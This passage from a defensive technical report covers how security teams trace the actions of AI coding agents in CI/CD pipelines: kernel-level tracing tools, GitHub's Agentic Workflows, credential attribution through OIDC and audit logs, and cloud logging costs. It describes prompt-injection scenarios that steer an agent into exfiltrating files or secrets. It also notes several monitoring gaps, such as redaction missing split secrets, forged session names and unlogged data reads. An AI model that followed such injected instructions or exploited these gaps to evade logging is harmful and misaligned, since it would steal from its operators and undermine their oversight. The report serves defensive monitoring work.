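Kurmi (2025) argues in *When AI Meets CI/CD* that general endpoint tools, even where they do run, record system calls without linking them to the workflow, job and step. An analyst would see a shell downloading a package but couldn't tell whether an approved step or an injected instruction had led to it. Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, sells a pipeline sensor that adds this context, so his comparison with rivals needs checking against current products. But the underlying problem is real, because kernel events describe processes and files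 and don't identify the pull request unless somebody adds that label.

### Linking model traffic to kernel events

Even a complete set of kernel records doesn't identify the model reply that led to a command. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover that link without changing the agent. Agents encrypt their traffic to the model provider, often with a shared library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to the library's send and receive functions, where the text is readable. It also attaches probes to process starts, file opens and connections.

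It then uses three clues to connect a reply to an event on the machine. The process that caused the event should descend from the agent, the event should follow the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and a filename, address or command from the reply may reappear in the system call's arguments. A second language model checks the linked events for suspicious behaviour.

In the main security test, an agent had to download and build a C project. The README directed it to a web page containing hidden instructions to send `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts, to a collection server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the trace a high attack score. In one of the other two tests, an agent kept repeating a failed web search, and in the other, six coding agents delayed one another over locked files. AgentSight increased running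 time by 0.4% to 4.9% across three programming tasks, with a mean of 2.9%.

These results show that the method can work, but not how many attacks it would miss or how many harmless runs it would flag. Three runs per task is also a small sample for measuring a difference of a few per cent. The time window is poorly suited to pipelines. A shell starts within milliseconds of the model's reply, but the theft in the invented job might happen 40 seconds later, during the tests. AgentSight would then have to rely on process lineage, because the stranger's address appeared nowhere in the model's reply.

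#### Labels that travel with files

Process lineage fails when a process that doesn't descend from the agent carries out the agent's action. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and tells cron, the Linux scheduler, to run it every hour. Cron is not a descendant of the agent, and the agent may have exited by the time cron starts the script.

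AgentLoupe numbers each exchange with the model when it captures the prompt. Processes that the agent starts inherit the number, as do the files they write and any process that later opens one of those files. When the script connects to the attacker, the record of the connection therefore includes the number of the exchange that produced the script. In a second test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the number on the file.

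Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would lose track of both attacks, but they didn't test it on either one. They also haven't measured how often AgentLoupe's labels spread to unrelated activity or get lost. The hourly script would probably never start on a runner that exists for a single job, so delayed attacks like this matter more on machines that stay up. A poisoned AGENTS.md can reach a new runner through the repository, but AgentLoupe's labels stay in one machine's kernel and wouldn't transfer with the file.

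Agent-Warden uses similar labels for processes and files but doesn't capture model traffic. Cui and colleagues repeated one scripted scenario 30 times on each of four combinations of hardware and software, and reconstructed the full chain every time. The scenario tests consistency more than coverage, since they designed it around the events that Agent-Warden tracks. Agent-Warden's prototype doesn't cover network connections or files that a program maps into memory, and it can lose a file's label when the kernel runs short of memory.

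Wong and Chen focus on the risk of linking a tool call to the wrong process, which can happen when matching by time because several agents or tests may run similar commands at the same moment. ExecWeave makes the match only if it finds exactly one compatible process, and marks it as an inference. Even with this rule, a missing kernel record can cause a wrong link as well as a gap. In one test, the sensor missed the true process, and ExecWeave linked the command to the one similar process that remained.

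| System | Source | Added running time | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Zheng and colleagues | 0.4–4.9% | Three case studies |
| AgentLoupe | Bao and colleagues | 4.5–8.0% | Two staged attacks |
| Agent-Warden | Cui and colleagues | 0.2–3.5% | One scripted scenario, repeated |
| ExecWeave (polling) | Wong and Chen | 62–409% | One real agent run, plus synthetic checks |

The workloads differ, so the overhead percentages can't be used to rank the systems. Bao and colleagues measured an overhead of 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on their own tasks. The overhead of the three eBPF-based systems looks small enough for most pipelines. The accuracy of their links is much less certain, and none of the four papers reports testing its system inside a pipeline run.

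### GitHub Agentic Workflows as a worked design

In March 2026, GitHub set out a design for running agents in pipelines that records activity at each boundary between components. The design assumes that an agent will try to read, write and communicate where it shouldn't, so the agent runs in its own container on the runner, and its traffic must pass through other containers it doesn't control.

| Component | Function | Main records |
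|---|---|---|
| Agent container | Runs the agent, without the model key or tool credentials | Execution log, access to environment variables |
| Firewall | Passes web traffic only to domains on a list | Domains requested, allowed or denied; copy of the policy |
| API proxy | Holds the model key and forwards model requests | Tokens used by each request, request and response metadata |
| MCP gateway | Starts tool servers in separate containers and holds their credentials | Tool calls, with size, duration and outcome |
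| Safe outputs | Holds the agent's proposed writes until it exits | Proposed changes and the items created from them |

In this setup, the helper in the invented theft would find no model key in the agent's environment, because the API proxy holds it. If the helper tried to send something else to the stranger's server, the firewall would block the request and log the denied domain. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* demonstrates this with a `curl` request to a domain that isn't on the list, which times out. For protocols other than HTTP and HTTPS, the firewall relies on kernel packet rules and their log.

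After the agent exits, a second AI agent in a separate job examines the first agent's proposed changes and the context of the run. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes this detection agent as a gate with no write access. If it finds a leaked secret or a malicious patch, the workflow fails before writing anything to the repository.

#### What an operator can reconstruct

GitHub stores most of the records as artifacts, which are files attached to the run. The job uploads them before the platform deletes the runner, so they outlast it. GitHub's *Artifacts* lists the prompt, the agent's execution log, its proposed output, the proxy's access log, the firewall's audit trail and the policy in force. An investigator can use these files to establish what the agent was told to do, which domains it tried to reach, which tools it called and what it tried to change.

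The command `gh aw audit` downloads a run's artifacts and produces a report from them. According to GitHub's *Auditing Workflows*, it can also compare runs, listing new domains, domains that changed from allowed to denied, and differences in tool calls and shell commands. The SOC can use earlier runs as a reference for what the workflow normally does, and a domain that doesn't appear in them is a reasonable place to start investigating.

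By default, the records help more with investigation than with live response. The job uploads its artifacts after the agent has finished, and somebody must copy them to the SIEM. GitHub's workflows can export OpenTelemetry traces, but only if their author configures it. The firewall blocks connections as they happen, so a company can stop some attacks before its SOC learns of them.

Before the upload, a redaction step searches the files for the workflow's secrets and replaces each with its first three characters followed by asterisks. It looks for exact values, so a secret that the agent had encoded or split in two would probably remain in the files.

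#### What the design does not cover

The listed artifacts do not include a complete record of the processes and files involved in each shell command, so an operator who wanted the process tree from the earlier example would also need a kernel sensor.

The firewall covers only the agent's container, so job steps that copy the code or set up a programming language run outside it. GitHub also permits a mode in which the agent can use programs installed on the runner, because many coding agents fail in a bare container. According to the documentation, the agent can read and write the runner's home directory in this mode, so it may be able to reach a credential file that an earlier step left there.

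The API proxy keeps the model key out of the container but doesn't authenticate the programs inside it. GitHub warns against treating the proxy as a barrier to code already running in the container. A malicious test could therefore send its own requests to the model, and the proxy's records might not distinguish them from the agent's.

GitHub's guarantees also depend on the kernel, the container software, the firewall and the MCP gateway working correctly. Its documentation excludes side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing, and covert channels, which hide messages in permitted activity. The *security architecture* from GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, adds that someone with administrator rights on the host could remove the network rules, and places that case outside the firewall's threat model.

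### Limits of kernel and network records

Encryption limits both kinds of record. Probes on an encryption library can read traffic only from programs that use that library, and they can't read data that a program encrypted beforehand. AgentLoupe also truncates each captured record at about 128 KiB. The captured traffic includes prompts and, usually, the API key in the request's header, so the sensor's storage needs the same protection as a full agent log.

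Misuse of permitted services is harder to detect because the traffic looks normal. Kurmi cites the attack on tj-actions, a popular set of GitHub Actions components, where attackers downloaded malicious code from `gist.githubusercontent.com`. GitHub owns that domain, but anyone can publish files there. An agent that reviews pull requests also needs access to GitHub, so if an injected instruction makes it post a secret in a comment, the proxy logs the traffic as an allowed connection.

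Agentic Workflows reduces this risk by holding and checking the agent's writes, but its firewall still filters traffic mainly by domain. In GitHub's example, an entry for `github.com` also allows `raw.githubusercontent.com`, which serves files from any public repository. That domain isn't a subdomain of `github.com`, so a company should test what its own list permits.

Work on remote tool servers leaves almost no trace on the runner. If the agent asks a hosted ticketing tool to delete a customer's record, the local records contain only the request and the reply. Wong and Chen point out that observing the local machine can't reveal the processes inside a remote tool server or a hosted model unless its operator supplies further telemetry. The SOC needs the ticketing service's audit log to see the deletion itself.

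These records also don't show why an action took place. A test suite that needs a database may read a configuration file that contains a password, and a thief may read the same file with the same system call. *EPISTEME* (2026) proposes that the agent program require the model to declare a reason for each tool call and then compare the declaration with the observed effects. A declared test run that opens another process's environment variables would stand out. But the model supplies the declaration, so an agent following an injected instruction might give a reason that fits the theft, such as checking that the test database is reachable.

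## Credential use: which token was used, and by which run

When the reviewing agent deletes a branch or opens a storage bucket, GitHub or the cloud provider records the request on servers the agent doesn't control. The record usually identifies the credential used, but often not the run that held it, and almost never the program on the runner that sent the request.

### Four events in the life of a credential

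People say that a run "used" a secret when they may mean any of four events, each with a different record.

| Event | Example from the invented job | Who records it | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made available | GitHub copies the model API key into the job | The code platform | Names of secrets only, and not on every plan |
| Read | A test helper reads the key from its environment | Nobody, unless a sensor on the runner catches it | No record in most pipelines |
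| Exchanged | The job trades a signed statement for a cloud token | The cloud provider's token service | No run identifier unless the workflow adds one |
| Used | A program sends a request with the key | The service that receives the request | The key, but not the process that sent it |

In 2025, GitHub's documentation listed an audit-log event, `workflows.prepared_workflow_job`, that records the names of the secrets passed to a job and the run's identifier. It is most useful after a theft. If a malicious component ran in 300 jobs, the SOC can list the secrets each job held and revoke them, even if it doesn't know which ones the component took.

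The SOC can rarely be sure which secrets were read in an affected job, because even a kernel sensor can miss a read. It should therefore treat every secret in that job as stolen.

A token exchange gives the SOC an extra record before the agent can access any cloud data. Using a stored key involves no exchange, so it doesn't create this record. If a thief copies a key during a run and uses it weeks later from another machine, the only new record is at the service that accepts it.

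### Credentials within an agent's reach

A pipeline agent may hold any of six kinds of credential, which differ considerably in how well they let analysts trace a service's records to the run.

| Credential | Typical lifetime | What the service can identify | Link to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Until somebody revokes it | The key | A gateway's log, or a separate key for each workflow |
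| GitHub repository token | Roughly the length of the job | A shared bot account and a hash of the token | The hash, if the job reported it |
| Package-registry token | Days to years | The publishing account or token | Signed build provenance, where the registry supports it |
| Stored cloud key | Until somebody revokes it | The account and key identifier | None if several jobs share the key |
| Federated cloud role | One hour by default on AWS | The role, the session and the token's subject | The session name, if the workflow sets it |
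| Developer's own authorisation | Set by the developer or the service | The developer | None, unless only one job has that token |

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards institute, describes two problems with the long-lived static keys in this table. They don't prove identity, so any person or program that obtains one can call the service, and companies tend to leave them in configuration files, markdown files and logs.

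The SOC depends on the provider for records of how the model API key was used. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered administrators usage totals by key in 2025. A theft may appear as a jump in spending, but if forty repositories share the key, the total doesn't show which one leaked it. Giving each workflow its own key takes little effort and narrows the search to one workflow.

Package registries have moved furthest from stored tokens. Since 2025, npm, the main JavaScript registry, has let pipelines publish with a federated identity. For public packages from public repositories, npm can also display provenance, a signed statement identifying the repository, workflow and run that produced a release. An investigator can then trace a suspicious version directly to the run that built it.

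### Workload identity federation, step by step

Suppose the invented job's storage bucket is on AWS. The run obtains access as follows.

1. The workflow file gives the job permission to request identity tokens. GitHub then places a request address and a temporary request credential in the job's environment.
2. A step in the job, often a ready-made login action, asks GitHub for a token and specifies its audience, meaning the service that should accept it.
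3. GitHub returns a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed document made up of named facts called claims.
4. The job sends the token to AWS and asks for a particular role.
5. AWS checks the signature, audience and expiry time, and compares the claims with the role's trust rule, which an administrator wrote in advance.
6. If everything matches, AWS issues a temporary credential for the role and logs the exchange.

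GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists the claims in a token, including the repository (`repository`), the source branch of a pull request (`head_ref`), the workflow file (`workflow_ref`), the run (`run_id`), the number of times somebody has retried it (`run_attempt`) and the job (`check_run_id`). GitHub (2025) added `check_run_id` in November 2025 because tokens had no identifier for the exact job until then. Forgejo, an open-source code platform, documents a sample token with many of the same claims and a lifetime of one hour.

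None of GitHub's standard claims identifies an agent. The `actor` claim contains the account that started the run, which in the hypothetical job belongs to whoever opened the pull request. Any process that can read the request credential can also request a token, so a malicious test would get a token with the same claims as the agent's.

#### The trust rule

Administrators usually base the trust rule on the audience and the subject (`sub`), a string that GitHub assembles from other claims. When a pull request triggers a run, the default subject has the form `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:pull_request`, which doesn't identify the branch, workflow or run. A rule that accepts this subject therefore accepts every pull-request workflow in the repository, including one that a contractor adds in the pull request itself.

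If the job refers to an environment, which is a named group of settings on GitHub, the subject contains the environment's name instead. The company can create an environment for the reviewing agent and give it its own cloud role, which makes the agent's job distinguishable from ordinary tests in the cloud logs. The environment also needs protection rules, because without them a pull request could add another job that refers to it.

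If an organisation gave up its GitHub name, a new owner could previously create a repository with the same name and get tokens with the same subject. Repositories created after 15 July 2026 have numeric identifiers in the subject, as in `repo:octo-org@123456/octo-repo@456789:pull_request`. Older ones keep the previous format until their owners opt in, rename them or transfer them. A large company's logs will therefore contain both formats for a while, and a SIEM rule that searches for the old format will miss the newer repositories.

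#### The log entry

AWS records the exchange in CloudTrail, its audit log, as an event named `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity`. The entry includes the time, the source address, the role, the session name, the token's subject and the identifier of the new temporary key. It doesn't include the whole token, so the signed `run_id` isn't logged when the token uses the default subject.

Microsoft Entra, Azure's identity service, logs the exchange with the sign-ins of service principals, which are accounts for programs. Google Cloud's token service logs it as a data-access event, and as of 2025 administrators had to turn on logging for most events of that kind themselves. A SOC should confirm that it receives the exchange entry before building any detection on it.

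### Carrying the run identifier into the cloud

AWS's login action for GitHub uses the same session name, `GitHubActions`, for every job unless the workflow sets another. One line in the workflow file changes this:

`role-session-name: review-${{ github.run_id }}-${{ github.run_attempt }}`

The first attempt at run 9123456789 then gets the session name `review-9123456789-1`. AWS logs this name with the token exchange and with each later request from that session, so an analyst who finds a suspicious request can look up the run in GitHub. AWS allows names of up to 64 characters, which leaves room for a short label for the agent.

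When forty jobs share a stored cloud key, CloudTrail shows the same account and key identifier for all of them. If twelve of the jobs were running when someone used the key to list the contents of a bucket, the analyst has to rule out eleven by time, source address and type of program. The source address helps less on GitHub-hosted runners than it would in an office, because the addresses come from a large pool shared with other customers. If the analyst can't identify the job, the company has to replace the key in all forty.

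Federation is better even when nobody has set the session name. Each exchange produces a temporary key with its own identifier, which appears in the log entries for the exchange and the requests that follow. The analyst can at least separate one session's activity from another's, and only has to match the exchange to a run.

However, the job chooses the session name, and AWS doesn't check it against the signed `run_id`. An agent that follows an injected instruction could request its own identity token, exchange it and label the session with another run's number. A trust rule can require names to follow a certain format, but a false number in that format would still pass. Comparing the name with GitHub's list of runs catches careless forgeries, such as the number of a run that had already finished or that belongs to another repository.

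A signed run ID would be stronger evidence of which run used a token. GitHub lets administrators choose which claims make up the token's subject, and AWS records the subject in CloudTrail when the token is exchanged, so including `run_id` in the subject should put the signed ID in the log. A team would have to test this on a spare repository first, because the custom subject replaces the default one, and GitHub warns that a provider may reject tokens if nobody has updated its trust rule beforehand. The rule would also need a wildcard, because the run ID changes with every run.

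Alternatively, the company can run the agent's job without permission to request identity tokens. A separate job could fetch the test data and pass the files to the reviewer, though it would also fetch data for reviews that don't need it. The agent then can't perform the exchange, so any session in its name would be suspicious.

### What code platforms' audit logs record

The same problem arises with requests to the code platform. An agent can push code, delete branches, change settings and post comments, and how much of this a SOC receives depends partly on what the company pays. GitHub's terms in late 2025 were roughly these:

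| Feature | Free and Team plans | Enterprise Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log in the web interface | Yes | Yes |
| Audit log through the API | No | Yes |
| Continuous streaming to a SIEM or storage | No | Yes |
| Events for individual API requests | No | In the stream, once an owner turns them on |

GitHub kept most events for 180 days but kept Git events, such as clones and pushes, for only seven. If someone copied a private repository with a stolen token and the company found out ten days later, the record of the copying would be gone unless the company had been streaming the log. A team on a cheaper plan can still read the log by hand, which works for an investigation but is nearly useless for raising an alert during a four-minute run.

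#### Finding a token by its hash

GitHub's audit log records a token's SHA-256 hash instead of the token itself, along with the type of authentication and, where they apply, the token's scopes, according to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*. Anyone with the token can calculate its hash, but can't practically turn the hash back into the token. If the SOC finds a leaked token on a website, it can calculate the hash and search the log for every event with the same hash. The feature covers personal access tokens, OAuth tokens and tokens of GitHub Apps, which are integrations with their own permissions. GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) announced similar data for Git activity, including activity that uses SSH keys and deploy keys.

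The amount of detail varies by event. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists fields for a change to an account's plan that include the token hash, a token identifier, a request identifier and the name of the client program. A copy of GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* lists fewer fields for the deletion of a workflow artifact. They include the type of authentication but not the token hash.

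The most detailed entry in that copy is available only through streaming. It includes the request's method, path, query string and body, the status code, the client program, the token hash and whether the actor is a bot. If the reviewing agent deleted a branch through GitHub's API, the entry would show a `DELETE` request, the path of the branch and the status of GitHub's reply.

The event has no field for the run, but the token hash can identify it because GitHub issues a fresh repository token for each job. A step that runs before the agent starts could hash the job's token and send the hash to the SIEM with the run identifier. The SOC could then match any later event that contains the same hash. A trial run should check whether GitHub logs this hash for the job's own token. A match identifies the job but does not show whether the agent or a malicious test sent the request.

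Source IP addresses would help analysts detect a token that has left its runner, because the use of a job's token from an unfamiliar network is strong evidence of theft. In 2025, GitHub omitted these addresses from the audit log by default, and only an owner on the Enterprise Cloud plan could turn them on, which is worth doing before an incident.

#### GitLab

GitLab divides the same features between its plans differently. As of 2025, it offered audit events on Premium and Ultimate, but streaming only on Ultimate. It streamed authenticated pushes, pulls and clones but did not store them in the audit log that administrators see, so Premium customers had no record of them there.

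A company that runs GitLab on its own servers can also use the log file where GitLab records each API request, including its path and status. The company can forward this file to its SIEM and keep it as long as it likes. Customers of GitLab's hosted service can't read the file, so they depend on the audit events.

GitLab also issues signed identity tokens for jobs, with claims that identify the project, branch, pipeline and job. The session-name method therefore works there too, using GitLab's pipeline and job identifiers instead of GitHub's run number.

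### Agents under a person's name

All of these methods trace a request to a job, but they fail when an agent borrows a credential that its owner also uses for something else. OpenID Foundation (2026), the body behind the OIDC standard, told NIST that this makes the agent and the owner indistinguishable in every audit log, SIEM and compliance report. It compared the practice to handing over a password, and its members described private equity firms whose AI assistants sign in to document and email systems this way.

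Pipelines can give engineers a reason to let agents use personal tokens. GitHub doesn't start new runs for most changes made with a job's repository token, to prevent workflows from triggering one another endlessly. If an agent opens a pull request with that token, the usual tests may not start automatically. An engineer can quickly solve this by storing her personal access token as a secret for the job to use.

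GitHub and GitLab attribute a job's actions differently by default. On GitHub, actions taken with the job's token appear under `github-actions[bot]`, an account that every workflow shares, so the log shows that a workflow acted but not which one. GitLab's job token has roughly the same access as the user who triggered the pipeline, so an agent's action can appear to be that user's.

Wrong attribution also slows detection, because the record looks normal. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes a May 2026 guide from six national cyber agencies, which describes an over-privileged agent acting under a trusted identity and leaving audit logs that "appear legitimate and delay detection". Help Net Security's *BlueFlag Security adds controls for AI agents working under developer identities* reports a claim by BlueFlag, which sells tools for this problem, that most developer identities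 used by agents have administrator permissions and no monitoring. The article doesn't give a sample size.

If the job must use the engineer's authority, she can partly fix the problem now by creating a token that only this job holds. GitHub will still attribute the agent's actions to her, but the token's hash will differ from those of her other tokens, so the SOC can keep a list of agents' token hashes to distinguish their actions from hers.

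### Separate identities and delegated tokens

More thorough remedies change who the credential belongs to, for example by giving every agent its own identity. Patel (2026), in *Zero Trust for Agentic Pipelines That Touch Cloud Production*, recommends that agents never use shared human credentials or general service accounts, and that each has limited permissions and a managed lifecycle. In *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI goes further and proposes binding a short-lived identity to verifiable claims, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. Services would check those claims at every critical operation, so a company could isolate an altered agent.

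On GitHub, a company can approximate this by creating a GitHub App for the reviewing agent. The agent's comments and API requests then appear under the App's name instead of the shared bot's, and each token expires after an hour. But the workflow needs the App's private key to obtain those tokens, and if the key is stored as a secret in the agent's job, the company has replaced one long-lived credential with another. It is better for a separate service to obtain the token and pass only the token to the agent.

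A separate identity also loses the person. The log shows that the review agent deleted a branch, and somebody still has to find out who asked for it. Delegated tokens are meant to preserve both names. OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app" prompts, has an extension called token exchange in which the `sub` claim identifies the person and a further claim, `act`, identifies the program acting for her:

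`"sub": "engineer-17", "act": {"sub": "review-agent"}`

The SOC can see that the agent acted on the engineer's authority only if the service logs both claims, because `sub` alone does not distinguish the agent from the engineer. GitLab has built something similar for its own agents, called composite identity. As GitLab described it in 2025, a request identifies both the agent's service account and the user who asked for the work, and it succeeds only if both have access.

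Credential use is harder to trace through a chain of agents. NHI Management Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* argues that on-behalf-of tokens don't fully settle what happens when agent A delegates to agent B, which then calls agent C, because identity and accountability can fragment. Token exchange can nest one `act` claim inside another to list earlier actors, but this works only if every service in the chain preserves the list. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may also act for several people in a single task.

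In a pipeline, it can be unclear which person a delegated token should name. In the invented job, a contractor opened the pull request but the company set up the review, and the agent's permissions shouldn't depend on who wrote the code. A scheduled agent has no user. For such jobs, it seems better to record a separate agent identity and the run identifier, since investigators can get the triggering account from the platform. Delegated tokens fit best when a developer asks an agent for a specific piece of work.

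Project Navi proposes a third arrangement for software-development agents, in which an untrusted agent sends its requests to a hardened broker and a privileged runner does the work. The agent's container does not need to hold the powerful credentials, and the broker is a natural place to log each request with the agent's name. GitHub's Agentic Workflows already separate the agent from its model key and tool credentials in a similar way. However, attackers would have a strong incentive to take control of the broker.

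### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has started to turn these ideas into guidance. In the February concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper lists goals close to a SOC's needs: access systems that can distinguish agents from people, links between users and the agents they authorise, and logs that tie each action to the non-human identity behind it. One of its three suggested use cases covers automated deployment pipelines with AI agents. The work was still at an early stage, and NIST asked the public how to make agents' logs tamper-proof.

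In its August post, NIST argued that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them. It named standards that companies can adopt now, including SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and DPoP, which ties a token to a private key so that a copied token alone is useless. If the agent and the tests share a trust domain on a runner, a thief might be able to copy the key as well, or send requests from the runner. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

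In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three co-authors, 2026) presented ten principles for such systems. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an accountable identity traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't meet every principle.

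NIST has not yet published the practical guide. In November 2026, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NCCoE, the NIST centre running it, still listed the project as soliciting comments. (NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI.) The planned guide will contain example builds from commercial products. Until it appears, a company can use the principles as questions for its suppliers but can't check a product against a finished NIST design.

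Some readers of the August post doubted that identity was the main problem. One commented that an agent can move to other tools and data that nobody had in mind when granting access, even if every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. Another objected that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does there. NIST partly concedes the point in its post, warning that even tightly restricted agents may exploit vulnerabilities or find orphaned credentials. It also cautions against asking a person to approve every step, because people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them.

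The objection is serious for the invented job. If an injected instruction makes the agent copy the whole test bucket, the agent will do so through the right role and in a session with the correct run number.

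## Access to cloud resources

When an agent uses a valid role to copy the test bucket, the cloud provider records the copying only if somebody has turned on data access logging, which AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure mostly leave off. All three providers separate administrative actions from data access. Administrative actions affect how a resource is set up, such as creating a bucket, editing a permission or deleting a virtual machine. Data access means reading or writing what the resource contains, such as a file in the bucket. Administrative actions are fairly rare, and providers keep a basic record of them at no charge. Customers usually pay for records of reads, and a busy bucket may serve hundreds of reads a second.

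### Default settings, delay and retention

The providers' documentation gave roughly these terms in 2025:

| Provider | Log | Default | Usual delay | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | CloudTrail management events | On | About 5 minutes | 90 days in the event history |
| AWS | CloudTrail data events | Off | About 5 minutes | As long as the customer keeps the files |
| Google Cloud | Admin Activity | On, and customers can't turn it off | Usually under a minute | 400 days |
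| Google Cloud | Data Access | Off, except for the BigQuery database | Usually under a minute | 30 days, adjustable |
| Azure | Activity Log | On | A few minutes | 90 days |
| Azure | Resource logs, including storage and Key Vault | Off | Up to 10 minutes for Key Vault | Set by the customer |
| Azure | Entra sign-ins by service principals | On | A few minutes | 7 or 30 days, depending on the licence |

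When logging is on, the cloud provider stores the record where an administrator can look it up. The SIEM receives nothing until someone sets up an export, which AWS calls a trail, Google a sink and Azure a diagnostic setting.

CloudTrail's average delivery delay of five minutes, which AWS doesn't guarantee, is longer than a four-minute run. AWS can also send the same events to EventBridge, a service that triggers other programs, in what AWS calls near real time. By default, EventBridge rules skip management events whose names start with `Get`, `List` or `Describe`, so a request for a secret wouldn't trigger a rule unless an administrator had changed it.

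The providers also differ in which actions they classify as management events and which as data access. AWS 
classifies reading a secret from its Secrets Manager as a management event and records it by default, while Google and Azure classify the same action as data access and don't record it by default. Google's Data Access logs also include requests that only read a resource's configuration, which Azure's Activity Log generally omits.

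Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intrusion in which Azure's omission of reads from the Activity Log could have mattered. The attacker used two service principals. One performed more than 300 discovery operations over about 15.5 hours, and the other attempted more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations within 35 minutes. The main burst lasted about seven minutes and included over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, most of which succeeded. The Activity Log records deletions by default, but the discovery operations were probably mostly reads, so a SOC with only that log might have seen the destruction and missed the long reconnaissance.

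### Four requests by the reviewing agent

Suppose an injected instruction has taken over the reviewing agent in the invented job, which uses an AWS bucket. The job assumes its role through OIDC with the session name `review-9123456789-1`. The agent lists the bucket, reads `orders-test.csv`, and then tries to get a database password from Secrets Manager, which its role doesn't permit.

| Step | Entry under default settings | Entry under full logging | Fields that identify the caller |
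|---|---|---|---|
| Obtains the role | `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity` | The same | Token subject, session name, identifier of the new key |
| Lists the bucket | None | `ListObjects`, with the bucket's name | Role, session name, key identifier, source address, client program |
| Reads the object | None | `GetObject`, with the names of the bucket and object | Role, session name, key identifier, source address, client program |
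| Asks for the secret | `GetSecretValue`, with an access-denied error | The same | Role, session name, key identifier, source address, client program |

CloudTrail puts the role and session name together in a field called `userIdentity.arn`, which for this job would read:

`arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/review-agent/review-9123456789-1`

The client program is weaker evidence, because the program itself supplies the name and can send a false one.

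Under default settings, the SOC could see the job obtain a role and fail to read a secret, but not what it did in between. The failed read is a good reason for an alert, since a code review doesn't need a database password. But the analyst who follows up the alert can't tell which files the agent took and has to assume it took every file in the bucket.

The default log sometimes contains an indirect trace of a read. If the company encrypts the bucket with a key in AWS's Key Management Service, the storage service has to send a decryption request, which CloudTrail records as a management event, often with the object's name. A common cost-saving option, S3 Bucket Keys, removes most of these requests, so an analyst can't conclude from a missing entry that nobody read the object.

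On Google Cloud and Azure, the same four steps leave less behind by default:

| Step | Google Cloud, default | Google Cloud, full logging | Azure, default | Azure, full logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtains access | None | `ExchangeToken` | Service principal sign-in | The same |
| Lists the files | None | `storage.objects.list` | None | `ListBlobs` |
| Reads a file | None | `storage.objects.get` | None | `GetBlob` |
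| Asks for a secret | None | `AccessSecretVersion` | None | `SecretGet` |

Google's log entries give the service account or federated identity that made the request and the network address it came from. For Azure's Key Vault, Microsoft's incident-response team points investigators to the fields for the application's identifier (`identity_claim_appid_g`), the identity type (`identity_claim_idtyp_s`), the status code (`httpStatusCode_d`) and the requested address (`requestUri_s`), which contains the secret's name. Like a shared key, the application identifier doesn't show which run made the request.

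Real malware makes some of the requests that AWS records by default. In May, Microsoft (2026) analysed malicious npm packages that have names similar to those of real packages and steal secrets from clouds and pipelines. On AWS, the malware checks whose credentials it has, tries to assume roles, and then lists and reads secrets in more than 16 regions. These are all management events, and a review job that requests secrets in 16 regions would be easy to recognise. However, AWS's event history shows only one region at a time, so an analyst who checks only the company's usual region could miss most of the requests. A trail that covers every region avoids this.

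### What full logging costs

Suppose a company's applications and pipelines read stored objects 500 million times a month, or about 190 times a second. If each read adds a 1.5 KB log entry, the logs grow by 750 GB a month.

At 2025 US list prices, AWS charged $0.10 per 100,000 data events, or $500 for the month. Google charged $0.50 per GiB after the first 50 GiB in each project, or about $324 for a single project. Azure had no separate charge for sending these logs to its own analysis service. The SIEM then charges to ingest the logs. Microsoft Sentinel, which is widely used, cost $4.30 per GB without a volume commitment, or $3,225 for the month.

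Suppose only 2% of the reads, or 10 million, involve buckets that a pipeline can reach, and the company logs only those reads.

| Monthly charge | All 500 million reads | 10 million selected reads |
|---|---|---|
| AWS data events | $500 | $10 |
| Google Cloud logging | $324 | $0 |
| Azure resource logs | $0 | $0 |
| SIEM ingestion, for any of the three | $3,225 | $65 |
| Total, depending on the cloud | $3,225 to $3,725 | $65 to $75 |

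On AWS, the annual costs are about $44,700 and $900. These totals exclude network transfer and long-term storage and depend heavily on entry size. If entries average 3 KB, the SIEM charge doubles.

The SIEM accounts for most of the bill, so a company on AWS could log every read to ordinary storage and send only the selected entries to the SIEM. Logging would cost about $500, storing the month's files less than $20, and sending the selected entries to the SIEM another $65. Investigators could then look up any read, but the SOC would get alerts only for the selected buckets.

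Cloud providers differ in how precisely a company can choose which data access to log. On AWS, it can select individual buckets or folders within them. It should leave out the bucket that receives the logs, because otherwise each delivery creates another entry. On Google Cloud, the company turns on data-access logging by service and project, then writes a filter to discard the entries it doesn't want. Azure's setting applies to a whole storage account or vault, which is a reason to keep sensitive files in a separate account.

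For pipeline agents, it seems safer to choose what to log by starting with what each role can access. Teams often go by how sensitive they think the data is, but an old backup that nobody has labelled may hold the same customer records as the production database. Requests for secrets are so much rarer than file reads that a company can usually log all of them.

### The providers' threat-detection services

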